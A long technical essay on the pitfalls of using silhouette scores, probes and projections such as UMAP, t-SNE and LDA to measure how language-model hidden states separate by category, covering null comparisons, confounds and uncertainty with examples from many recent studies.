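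A few unusual points can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. They then added one point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, most points are closer to the mean than to any other point, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of nearly all the others and the two clusters disappeared from the plot.

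They ran a similar test on text, using 2,225 BBC news articles labelled by topic and represented by 1,024-dimensional vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points between clusters roughly halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers caused no comparable drop. In the full space, a distant outlier with a category label can lower the score considerably, but t-SNE tends to place it next to the other points. A researcher who computes the score only on the plot can therefore miss prompts they ought to inspect.

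### Does projection make the score more useful?

Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, tested how often the usual silhouette threshold of 0.5 detects real groups. They simulated datasets of 1,000 observations with 15 features, varying how many features differed between the groups and by how much. They ran several clustering algorithms on each dataset, with and without first projecting it to two dimensions, and computed the silhouette score of the clusters.

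For two groups of equal size, no dataset reached 0.5 without projection. This is expected, because the formula for round clouds gives about 0.44 even when all 15 features differ by 2.1 standard deviations, the largest difference in the simulations. After UMAP, k-means clusters reached 0.5 when two thirds of the features differed by 0.8 standard deviations, or when one third differed by 1.3.

The scores rose because UMAP changed the distances, not because the clusters were better. K-means recovered the true groups about equally well with and without projection. UMAP moved group centres closer together when they were less than 3 standard deviations apart, and further apart when the gap was more than 4. A threshold of 0.5 therefore means something different on a UMAP plot than in the full space.

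The groups in these simulations were real, so passing the threshold was correct. Dalmaijer and colleagues also found no false positives in data with no groups, but that data had only two features and they did not project it. Their result therefore doesn't rule out false positives after UMAP.

Projection did improve the clusters themselves in a study of photographs. In *Dimensionally Reduced Open-World Clustering*, Ozbey and Diochnos (2025) grouped images without labels, using 1,536-dimensional vectors from the vision model DINOv2. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, k-means put 91.0% of the images in the right class. Reducing the vectors to 30 dimensions with PCA made no real difference (90.8%). Reducing them to three dimensions with UMAP raised the figure to 95.2%, or 99.1% when they first scaled the vectors to length 1. The results probably differ from Dalmaijer's simulations because k-means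 already suits the Gaussian groups in those simulations, whereas image classes may form curved or uneven groups that UMAP makes more compact.

After projection, the silhouette score was also a better guide to clustering accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two rose by more than 10% across projection methods. Ozbey and Diochnos then used the score to choose the number of clusters for a random set of 25 classes from a larger dataset. In the original space, the clustering with the highest score was 76.8% accurate. After UMAP, the clustering with the highest score was also the most accurate, at 94.4%.

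This is good evidence for using a projected score to choose between clusterings of the same points in the same projection. It does not show that the score's value measures separation in the full space. Comparing a model's layers is also a different task, because each layer needs its own projection.

### Different plots from the same states

UMAP and t-SNE usually involve some randomness, so two runs can give different scores. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) runs UMAP twice with the same settings on 19,029 nerve-fibre paths in the brain, each with 40 features and one of eight labels. In one plot a class forms a single cluster, and in the other a second class cuts it in two. The silhouette score is higher when the class is intact, but it can't show which plot is closer to the data.

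The projection's settings matter as well. With three clear clusters of 50 points each, t-SNE at a perplexity of 2 broke every cluster into many small pieces. At a perplexity of 149, most of the neighbour weight linked points from different clusters. A researcher who tries several settings and keeps the plot with the highest silhouette score has used the labels to choose the projection, even if the algorithm never received them.

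Van der Hoorn and colleagues examine the neighbour graph before the algorithm draws anything, to find out where a missing or broken cluster comes from. Their precision measures how much of a point's link weight goes to points with the same label, and their recall measures how well the members of a category are linked to one another. In the fibre example, the graph connected all members of the split class, so the split was an artefact of the drawing. For hidden states, the same check would show whether prompts in a category are neighbours in the full space, but not how far apart the categories are.

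### Projections fitted with the labels

Some projections, such as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), use the labels directly. LDA finds directions that place the group means far apart relative to the spread within the groups, and for k groups there are at most k − 1 of them. If the researcher scores the same points used to fit the projection, the score can be high whatever the labels are.

Even a simpler method, projecting onto the line through the two group means, can give a high silhouette score to groups that differ only by chance. Suppose 200 hidden states come from a single round cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and are split at random into two groups of 100. The true means are identical, but the sample means differ slightly in each coordinate, and these differences add up to a distance of about 9σ. Along the line between the sample means, each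 group has a standard deviation of only about σ, so the score is 0.87. This is almost as high as the 0.89 for two groups whose true centres are 10σ apart.

| | Score on the 200 states used for fitting | Score on new states |
|---|---|---|
| True centres 10σ apart | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Labels from a coin toss | 0.87 | about 0 |

Scoring the new states shows the difference because their random variation is unrelated to the direction fitted to the old ones. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it avoids this problem unless the researcher looks through many components and reports the ones that separate the groups best.

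When there are more dimensions than points, LDA can usually find a direction on which all the members of each group land on the same spot. The distances within groups are then 0 and the silhouette score is a perfect 1, whatever the labels are. Statisticians call this data piling. *Sparse Fisher's Linear Discriminant Analysis for Partially Labeled Data* (2015) explains that such a direction depends on chance features of the training sample and does worse on new data.

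In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013), a direction fitted to two arbitrary groups of pure Gaussian noise in 1,000 dimensions separated them, and so did new directions fitted after shuffling the labels. In *Function Preserving Projection for Scalable Exploration of High-Dimensional Data* (2019), a two-dimensional projection fitted to a genetic dataset with 20,531 dimensions and 801 samples separated the classes in the training data but not in the test data. The paper suggests that overfitting is often not a concern with more than 20 samples per dimension, which would mean over 80,000 prompts for 4,096-dimensional hidden states.

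Held-out data can also show a real but smaller benefit. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) predicts whether language models will solve a mathematics problem within a given number of tokens. It uses LDA, fitted to the subject and difficulty labels of 1,400 problems, to reduce a 4,096-dimensional embedding of each problem to ten numbers. Information about the problem cut the prediction error by 19% on those problems but by only 6% on 1,387 others. The prediction model itself may have overfitted slightly, but the 6% figure is the relevant one for new problems.

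*What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) shows how to compute a silhouette score after LDA properly. The study measured how well the models' internal states group the sounds of Dutch. The researchers fitted PCA and LDA, each with 36 dimensions, on a training set and computed the scores on recordings of other speakers. Holding out whole speakers is stricter than holding out random recordings, because a projection could otherwise benefit from features of individual voices. For prompts, the equivalent would be to hold out whole topics or source datasets.

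### In which space did the researcher compute the score?

*Psychological Concept Neurons*, a 2026 study of personality concepts, shows why a paper needs to answer this question clearly. The researchers gave language models the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire, 12 for each of five traits, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They plotted each layer with UMAP and printed a silhouette score on each plot. The score is higher in early and middle layers and tends to fall in later ones, but linear probes reach high accuracy about a fifth of the way through the model and keep it to the last layer.

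*Psychological Concept Neurons* computes its score from the UMAP points, while its probes use the hidden states themselves, so the two results differ in both the measure and the space. The traits move closer together in the plots of the later layers, but this doesn't establish that they do so in the hidden states. They may become less separated in the full space while remaining decodable, or UMAP may lay out the later layers differently even though their separation has hardly changed.

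The small number of statements makes the second explanation more plausible. Each statement has only 11 others with the same trait. UMAP uses 15 neighbours by default, so if the researchers kept the default, every neighbourhood had to include statements about other traits. The study also finds that the average distance between statements about the same trait grows with depth, but this is also a distance in the plot. UMAP makes a new layout for each layer, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states spread out.

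The study's main conclusions come from probes and from interventions on large groups of neurons, so they don't depend on these scores. Computing the silhouette score on the original hidden states at every layer would show whether the decline comes from the model or from UMAP, and would take almost no time with 60 points.

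## What should a score be compared with?

A silhouette score of 0.2 can be high for one set of hidden states and low for another, because the number of dimensions, the distance metric and any projection all affect it. Researchers therefore need a null comparison, which is the score the same procedure gives when the claimed structure is absent and everything else is unchanged. There are several such comparisons, and each rules out a different explanation of the separation.

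| Null comparison | What it rules out | What could still produce the separation |
|---|---|---|
| The same states with shuffled labels | Chance | Any consistent difference, however small |
| Data without groups, put through the same clustering algorithm | The algorithm's own effect | Outliers or an irregular shape |
| The same model before training | Separation already present in the text | Features of the text that training made more prominent |
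| A classifier that receives only the words | Vocabulary | Word order, length or format |

### Shuffled labels

To find out what scores chance alone would produce, a researcher shuffles the category labels among the prompts, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps 200 times. If the real score is higher than all 200 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the distances between hidden states, so the repeats take little computing.

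Testing against shuffled labels matters more for probes than for silhouette scores, because a probe can fit arbitrary labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trains probes on 100 prompts, each represented by 8,192 coordinates. It measures accuracy on held-out prompts and reruns the entire procedure on shuffled labels 200 times per layer. *To See or To Please* (2026) uses random labels to answer the objection that any two groups might be separable in so many dimensions. In three models that process images and text, probe accuracy was at least 0.99 in distinguishing states recorded with an image from states recorded without one. With random labels, accuracy never exceeded 0.53 at any layer of any model.

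With many prompts, even a tiny separation can score significantly higher than shuffled labels. For two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions with 100 prompts each, shuffled scores differ from zero by only about 0.0001, and centres 1.7σ apart have a roughly even chance of passing at the 5% level. With 10,000 prompts each, a gap of 0.17σ is enough for this, although the silhouette score is then about 0.000002 and the best possible classifier is right only 53% of the time. A low p-value shows that the groups differ, but the score itself or a probe is needed to measure by how much.

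### Clusters found by an algorithm

Shuffling the labels is a fair test only if they were chosen without using the hidden states. A clustering algorithm forms its groups from the distances between those states, so the groups will score well even when the data have no clusters.

Suppose points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and an algorithm cuts the line at 0.5. A point at position x in the left half has these average distances to its own half and to the other half:

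a = x² + (0.5 − x)²

b = 0.75 − x

The point at 0.25 is on average 0.125 from the points in its own half (a) and 0.5 from those in the other half (b), so it scores 0.75. A point right at the cut scores 0. The mean over the whole line is 2 − (5/4) ln 3, or about 0.63, which falls in the band Kaufman and Rousseeuw call a reasonable structure. Random halves of the same points score about 0, so the cut would score higher than all 200 of 200 shuffles.

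The effect weakens with more dimensions but doesn't disappear. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, ran k-means on simulated datasets of 2,000 points with six variables and on a survey of 8,360 students. They chose the number of clusters by the silhouette score and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well repeated runs agreed.

| Data | Clusters chosen | Silhouette score | Agreement between runs |
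|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 10 | 0.135 | 0.33 |
| One round Gaussian cloud | 7 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| One elongated Gaussian cloud | 2 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Survey of students | 2 | 0.31 | 0.999 |

K-means cut the elongated cloud in half at the same place every time, so repeatedly getting the same clusters doesn't show that they are real. The survey results look much like those for the elongated cloud, and Pinto and colleagues interpret the two groups of students as the lower and upper parts of a continuum of anxiety. For comparison, simulated data with five real groups scored 0.82.

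A better null comparison runs the same algorithm on data without groups. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) does this for khipus, the knotted cords the Inka used to keep records. The clusters had a silhouette score of 0.062 in the original features. The researchers then shuffled each feature separately, which keeps its range of values but destroys any relation between features, and ran the same pipeline 1,000 times. The average score was now 0.259, so the real clusters were less separated than those the algorithm found after shuffling.

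The result depends on how the researcher generates the data without groups. The khipu clusters beat a Gaussian cloud with the same means and covariances, but only weakly. The researchers attribute this to features with many zeros, which a Gaussian doesn't reproduce. SigClust, a test for a division into two clusters, also simulates a single Gaussian cloud and clusters it with k-means. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) notes that SigClust is strictly a test of whether the data are Gaussian. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) warns that data can pass such tests just because they are skewed or contain outliers, and that passing doesn't validate every cluster.

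The gap statistic, an older method, compares the scatter within clusters with that in evenly spread reference data. *The elbow statistic* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) describes two versions. One spreads the reference points over the range of each original feature, and the other spreads them over a box aligned with the principal components. The aligned box is the better choice for hidden states because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Data without clusters can score higher than a null that ignores this difference, as the scores for the round and elongated clouds show.

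### Do solutions to mathematics problems form clusters?

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, asked whether language models organise mathematics by topic, such as geometry, or by approach, such as checking cases one by one. Eight models solved 3,800 problems from five sources. The researchers described each solution by the average size of the activations in each part of the network, and by that size multiplied by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that part's weights. They clustered these descriptions rather than the hidden states themselves, reducing them to 20 dimensions, scaling them to length 1 and running k-means separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and source.

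The mean silhouette score was 0.204, with a range from 0.123 to 0.323. In all 40 cases, the clusters scored higher than every one of 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. Goudarzi and colleagues say that this "establishes that the clusters are real".

Beating random partitions doesn't show that the hidden states form separate clusters, because the evenly spread line would pass the same test. K-means looks for compact groups, so it should beat random groups on almost any data. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, from 5 to 12, by the highest silhouette score, an advantage that the random partitions didn't have. The test is so easy that clusters based only on the words of the written solutions, reported in an appendix, also passed it in all 40 cases.

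The score of 0.204 is not clearly higher than data without groups would give. Pinto and colleagues also ran a version of k-means that compares only directions, which resembles clustering vectors of length 1. The cosine silhouette was about 0.23 for the round cloud and 0.46 for the elongated one. For vectors of length 1, these correspond to Euclidean scores of roughly 0.12 and 0.27, one lower than 0.204 and one higher. The comparison is loose because the simulations had six dimensions instead of 20 and mostly different numbers of clusters. A proper test would simulate ungrouped data with the same covariance as the real descriptions and repeat every step, including the choice of k.

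The study's other tests are more informative. In one, two language-model judges examined the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster. One found a specific shared approach in 82% of clusters and the other in 77%, compared with 6% and 11% for sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters. This is good evidence that solutions with similar descriptions tend to use similar approaches. But the five points nearest the centre of any compact region are close together, even if the region is an arbitrary slice of a continuum. A fairer control would be a randomly chosen solution and its four nearest neighbours. If the judges found a shared approach in those sets just as often, the test would give no evidence that the cluster boundaries mark real divisions.

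Another test compared the clusters with the topic labels. Only 37% of the activation clusters consisted mainly of one topic, compared with 82% of the word-based clusters. Both sets came from k-means, so the algorithm can't explain the difference. This gap supports the claim that activations follow topic less closely than the text does. It doesn't show that activations follow approach instead, because noisy clusters would also match topics poorly and the researchers report no judge results for the word-based clusters.

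In the last test, the researchers changed the prompts for 50 problems, either asking each model to solve the problem by different approaches or paraphrasing it. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the paraphrases stayed in the original cluster. The different approaches fell into at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of problems, depending on the model.

These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts single prompts and the second counts sets of prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 72% of paraphrases stayed in place. If three approach prompts behaved like independent paraphrases, all three would stay 0.72³ = 37% of the time, so about 63% of problems would count as shifted, close to the observed 64%. For Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives 45%, but the observed figure was 94%. These calculated figures are likely to be somewhat too high, because problems had an average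 of 2.6 approach prompts and paraphrases of one problem probably move together. The evidence that approach matters more than wording is therefore strong for some models and weak for others. Even where it is strong, it shows only that the descriptions respond to the approach, which they could do without forming separate groups.

### The same model before training

An untrained model has random weights and has learned nothing about harm or truth, but it can still separate prompts. Its lookup table gives every token a different random vector, and its random layers partly preserve the distances between prompts with different words. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for single coordinates, or small sets of them, that respond to a particular feature of the input. Three trained models had average AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.84, while untrained copies reached 0.60 to 0.68.

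For harmful prompts, the untrained score can be far higher. Researchers examined 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the open-weight model Olmo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, and for each of seven kinds of harm, they computed the direction in layer 15 from the mean state of harmless prompts to the mean state of harmful ones. They then tested each direction on new prompts from the same datasets. The AUROC was already around 0.9 at initialisation, before any training.

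The researchers then had a language model reword the test prompts. For some kinds of harm, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations it stayed near its maximum even at initialisation, so something other than the replaced words must also have separated those prompts. A further test used harmless prompts made by replacing only the harmful content of harmful ones. On this test the untrained model was near chance and separation grew during training, an effect the original test could not show.

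Shuffled labels would not have revealed the problem, because the real labels clearly beat chance: the average AUROC over 20 shuffles was 0.51. A single shuffle is not a reliable comparison, since AUROC varied widely between shuffles at later checkpoints. The researchers scored each direction against the true labels, and in a trained model a small surplus of harmful prompts in one shuffled group can be enough to point the direction towards the real difference or away from it.

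Many models have no public early checkpoints, so a researcher can instead use a copy initialised with random weights, or the token vectors from the lookup table, before any layer has processed them. The token vectors can't serve as a baseline at the last token of a fixed chat template, because that token is the same for every prompt. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) shows the same problem with true and false sentences. When every sentence ended in a full stop, the AUROC before the first layer was exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, and the average AUROC was 0.534. To measure what the words contribute, a researcher would have to average the token vectors over the whole prompt.

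### A classifier that receives only the words

A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in each prompt and learns a weight for each word. If it does as well as a probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tests classifiers of this kind on harmful and harmless prompts. Their accuracy was between 0.84 and 1.00, mostly above 0.95, and close to the probes' accuracy.

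How well a word-based classifier performs depends on the category. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), one reached an AUROC of 0.90 for toxic language. For positive and negative sentiment it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for hidden states. It probably did worse on sentiment because the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" depends on how the words combine.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports several comparisons for a probe that distinguishes ten emotions:

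| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest group mean, selected layer | 52.1% |
| Probe on token vectors, before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Word-based classifier | 54.6% |
| Probe, best layer | 63.6% |

The probe scores 53.6 percentage points above guessing. A classifier that uses only the words scores 44.6 points above guessing, so the hidden states add 9 points. The method based on distances to the group means, which is the most similar to a silhouette score, does slightly worse than the words-only classifier.

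Choo and colleagues made a more demanding comparison using TACIT, their system for classifying whether a query needs outside information, needs processing, or asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes got all three properties right for 94% of queries, compared with 83% for a bag-of-words classifier. The researchers then wrote 220 queries with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the query already includes the requested number. On these queries, the probes scored 60% and the bag-of-words classifier scored 39%.

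The wider gap is good evidence that the hidden states contain more than vocabulary. A classifier trained on sentence embeddings scored 37% on the misleading queries, no better than the bag of words. But the probes lost 34 percentage points, so misleading wording affects them too.

When asked to classify the original queries in words, Llama was fully right only 68% of the time. The probe was right and the verbal answer wrong for 29.6% of queries, and the reverse was true for 3.6%. This comparison doesn't rule out any explanation of the probe's accuracy. It is also uneven, because the probe learned from 1,600 labelled queries, whereas Llama's prompt contained definitions and four examples.

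The word-based comparison is harder for a silhouette score. Computing a second score on word counts doesn't help much, because scores from spaces with different dimensions and variances aren't comparable. It is better to score the hidden states only on prompts where vocabulary is uninformative or misleading, as in the TACIT test.

### How uncertain is the score?

Researchers often write prompts in families, for example by filling different names into one template. Such prompts aren't independent, and treating them as if they were makes a result look too precise. If a study has 100 families of eight prompts, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the 800 prompts carry only as much information as 800/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 178, independent ones. In this example, a confidence interval that ignores the families is too narrow by a factor of 2.1.

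The usual remedy is a bootstrap that draws whole families at random, with replacement, and recomputes the result thousands of times. Choo and colleagues did this for the part of their test set that consists of families, and got an interval of 92.5% to 95.4% for the 94% accuracy. They also kept each family in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

Drawing prompts with replacement raises a silhouette score, because copies of the same prompt are at distance 0 from each other and make each group look tighter. With m prompts in a group, a score near zero rises by about 1/m. For 100 prompts that is 0.01, which is more than the score of 0.006 for the two clouds in 4,096 dimensions. Leaving out the distances between copies removes the effect.

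A score may fail to beat its null because there is too little data or because the data rarely show the distinction. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, found that probes for demographic attributes had an AUROC close to 1 when every sentence contained a marker such as "he" or "she". In more realistic text, where many sentences have no marker, the AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.75. If 30% of sentences have a marker, their formula gives a maximum AUROC of about 0.76, even when the marked sentences separate perfectly. Hai and Li recommend calling a failed test on too small a sample "underpowered" rather than concluding that the model is unbiased.

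Choosing the best layer biases the score in the other direction, since the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. Vicidomini measured this with 45 pairs of true and false sentences. He randomly swapped the labels within pairs, repeated the search over all 29 layers, and recorded the best AUROC. It averaged 0.588, rather than the 0.5 expected by chance, and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of runs. The real labels gave 0.938, well above that range, but an AUROC of 0.65 would have meant little.

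Another solution is to choose the layer on some of the data and measure the result on the rest. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares this with reporting the best of 12 layers directly, which raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. An increase of that size matters when the claimed advantage is also small. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) defines the contribution of the hidden state as the probe's peak accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. If the peak is the best of many layers on the same test data, an advantage of one or two percentage points could come entirely from choosing the layer this way. The problem is smaller for silhouette scores. With hundreds of prompts, even the best layer should score close to zero when the labels are shuffled.

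The baseline has its own uncertainty. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether a model had seen a benchmark during training, and subtracted a baseline for ordinary differences between the two sets of text. Across different random splits of the data, that baseline varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label results. The study's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the baseline's uncertainty.

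## Which difference between the prompts produces the separation?

A score that is better with the real labels than with shuffled ones shows that the two groups of prompts differ in some way that affects the hidden states, but this may not be the difference the labels describe. If the harmful prompts come from one dataset and the harmless prompts from another, they may also differ in length, topic, punctuation and author. Such a property is a confound if it varies with the label and could produce the separation by itself.

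Clusters found by an algorithm have the same problem. In the study of mathematics solutions, DeepMind Mathematics had the highest average silhouette score of any source, and its problems follow strict templates. Goudarzi and colleagues link the high score to the similar approaches these problems require. But a template fixes the wording as well as the approach, so either could explain the score.

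### Wrong answers about famous and obscure people

Some methods for detecting made-up answers assume that a model's hidden states differ between true and false answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject. A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together in its training data. This false answer comes from the same kind of learned association as a correct one. For an obscure person, the model has no such association and produces a plausible place name.

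Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Llama completed 3,506 of them correctly. To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. For Llama this gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. They then compared each kind with the correct answers:

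| Measure | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score, Llama | 0.397 | 0.002 |
| Silhouette score, Mistral | 0.327 | −0.001 |
| AUROC of a probe on the last token, Llama | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of a probe on the last token, Mistral | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Unassociated errors make up 84% of Llama's wrong answers, so a researcher who labelled the answers only "right" and "wrong" would probably have found a clear separation and might have concluded that the model represents truth.

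The groups also differ in how famous the subjects are. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. Llama's answers about the least popular subjects were 94% unassociated errors and 5% correct, compared with 34% and 52% for the most popular. Page views alone distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probe's 0.93, but were no better than chance for associated errors (0.48). The separation could therefore reflect recall, fame or something else correlated with both. Comparing only subjects of similar popularity would help distinguish these explanations.

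Part of the separation may also follow from how Cheang and colleagues defined the two kinds of error. If blocking attention to the name hardly changes the output, the state at the last token probably contains little about the subject and mostly reflects the sentence template. Many prompts share a template, so these states resemble one another. At layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 among unassociated errors and about 0.2 within each of the other two groups. The researchers acknowledge that their definition makes some of their attention results expected. For independent evidence, they corrupt the states at the subject and at the last token. But this test also measures how much the output depends on those states, so it is not entirely independent of the definition.

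The result for associated errors is less vulnerable to this objection. Selecting errors that depend on the subject makes them similar to correct answers in that respect, but the two groups still differ in truth. If truth had a large effect on the hidden states, the groups should have separated anyway. The probe's AUROC of 0.69 suggests that truth has a small effect.

Cheang and colleagues present their silhouette scores as a check on t-SNE plots of layer 25, but they say only that they used the "hidden representations", without specifying the layer, distance or space. The Davies–Bouldin index they report for Llama's unassociated errors, 0.93, is too low for the full space at that layer. If all the states have length 1, average cosine similarities of 0.5 and 0.2 within the two groups imply spreads of 0.71 and 0.89. The group means then have lengths of 0.71 and 0.45, so they can be at most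 about 1.15 apart. The index is the sum of the spreads divided by the distance between the means, so it would be at least 1.60/1.15 = 1.39. Even if the two groups have different lengths, the index can't fall below 1.

The scores may therefore come from another layer or from the t-SNE plot. If they come from the plot, a score of 0.397 is weak evidence about separation in the full space. The probes used the hidden states themselves, so the contrast between the two kinds of error doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

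The contrast also appeared when the researchers trained Llama to decline questions. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, with 1,000 correct answers left unchanged, the model declined 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind. It declined 28% of the associated kind, close to the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

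### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

Sometimes a confound matches the label exactly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, set up such a case on purpose, because it is common in studies of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems for each of three kinds of reasoning:

| Kind of reasoning | Dataset | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
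| Deduction (what must follow from the premises) | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 |
| Induction (generalising from cases) | ARC-Challenge | 4 |
| Abduction (finding the best explanation) | αNLI | 2 |

At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last prompt token identified the kind of reasoning with 100% cross-validated accuracy. A UMAP plot showed three clean clusters, and a test with shuffled labels gave p < 0.0002. These results don't establish that the model has a separate internal state for each kind of reasoning, because the separation could also reflect where the problems came from.

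The conclusion doesn't follow, because a probe that recognises LogiQA gets every deductive problem right whether or not the model represents deduction. Sahoo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the dataset, and it was 100% accurate too. This is the same test with the labels renamed, so it only illustrates the problem. The number of options is not the only cue, because the probe was still nearly perfect when they left out αNLI and every remaining problem had four options.

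They also report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3% of the time. This looks like a mistake, because a rule that answers "abduction" for two options and "deduction" for four would be right on two thirds of the problems.

Sahoo and colleagues call their residual test the key result. They fitted a regression that predicts each hidden state from its dataset, number of options and response length, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% on the original hidden states to about 33.5% on the residuals, which is chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

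However, this test would have given the same result even if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning. Each kind of reasoning has its own dataset, so regressing out the dataset subtracts each group's mean from its members. (They used ridge regression, which subtracts slightly less.) All three groups then have the same mean, and a logistic regression fitted to groups with equal means does best with all its weights at zero. The test therefore removes every average difference between the groups, including any due to the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove a genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length.

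The case against separate reasoning states rests on the experiment's design and on an intervention. Because of the design, analyzing these prompts alone cannot show that reasoning produces the separation. In the intervention, the researchers added the difference between two group means to the hidden states while the model worked on problems it had previously got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when the researchers added random directions of the same size. With five of the 20 random directions, it solved at least as many problems, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

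This gives no evidence that the direction between the groups matters for reasoning, but the test used at most 15 problems. The two percentages therefore differ by little more than one problem, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The researchers also compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each kind of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended kind for 42.5% of problems, against 33.3% by chance. They take this as a sign that the model uses largely the same strategy for all the problems. With several hundred problems, however, a nine-point gap is about five standard errors, so the reasoning, or at least its wording, varies somewhat with the type of problem. A better comparison would use different kinds of reasoning within one dataset, as Sahoo and colleagues propose for LogiQA.

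### Harmful prompts and harmless copies

Researchers can break the link between a label and a confound by writing new prompts. *False Sense of Security* trained classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary instructions by their last-layer hidden states. It then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers were right on at least 98.6% of the original test prompts, but they recognised only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless.

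GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts from two of the datasets without changing what they asked for. The classifiers' accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Both versions of the prompts are harmless, so the classifiers must have relied heavily on phrasing. They also recognised only 0–43% of harmful prompts from datasets they had not been trained on.

PCA plots from the same study show harmful prompts and their cleaned versions in the same cluster, and prompts from other datasets in their own clusters. A silhouette score for harmful prompts against ordinary instructions could therefore be high mainly because the two sets are phrased differently. The study doesn't report such a score.

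The hidden states may still contain information about harm despite these results. PCA can hide a difference along a direction with little variance. The classifiers' training data also included no cleaned prompts, so training didn't favor harm over phrasing as a cue. In the Olmo 3 checkpoints described earlier, harmful prompts separated from copies without the harmful content, and this separation grew during training.

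When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to capture this. But they asked only about the original datasets, where word counts alone usually give over 95% accuracy. Asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

### Crossing the label with the confound

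A crossed design includes every combination of label and confound, such as harmful and harmless prompts in both multiple-choice and conversational format. Suppose the hidden states of two prompts with the same label and format are typically 10 apart. Suppose also that a difference in format adds 100 to the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states, and a difference in harmfulness adds 9.

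| Prompts | Groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful in one format, harmless in the other | Harmful and harmless | 0.31 |
| All four combinations, equally common | Harmful and harmless | 0.03 |
| All four combinations, equally common | The two formats | 0.29 |
| One format only | Harmful and harmless | 0.04 |

The score in the first row would still be 0.29 if harmfulness made no difference. The crossed design shows that format accounts for most of the separation and that harmfulness makes a small difference of its own. Both labellings use the same points and distances, so their scores are much easier to compare than scores from two studies. Using only one format raises the harmfulness score slightly, because differences in format no longer increase the distances within each group.

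The emotion study, *Whether, Not Which*, scored two labellings of the same hidden states in this way. It used two sets of texts covering the same eight emotions. One has 80 crowdsourced texts with explicit emotion words. The other has 96 short scenes, written by a clinical psychologist, that suggest an emotion without naming it. One scene, for example, describes a table set for two with one plate untouched.

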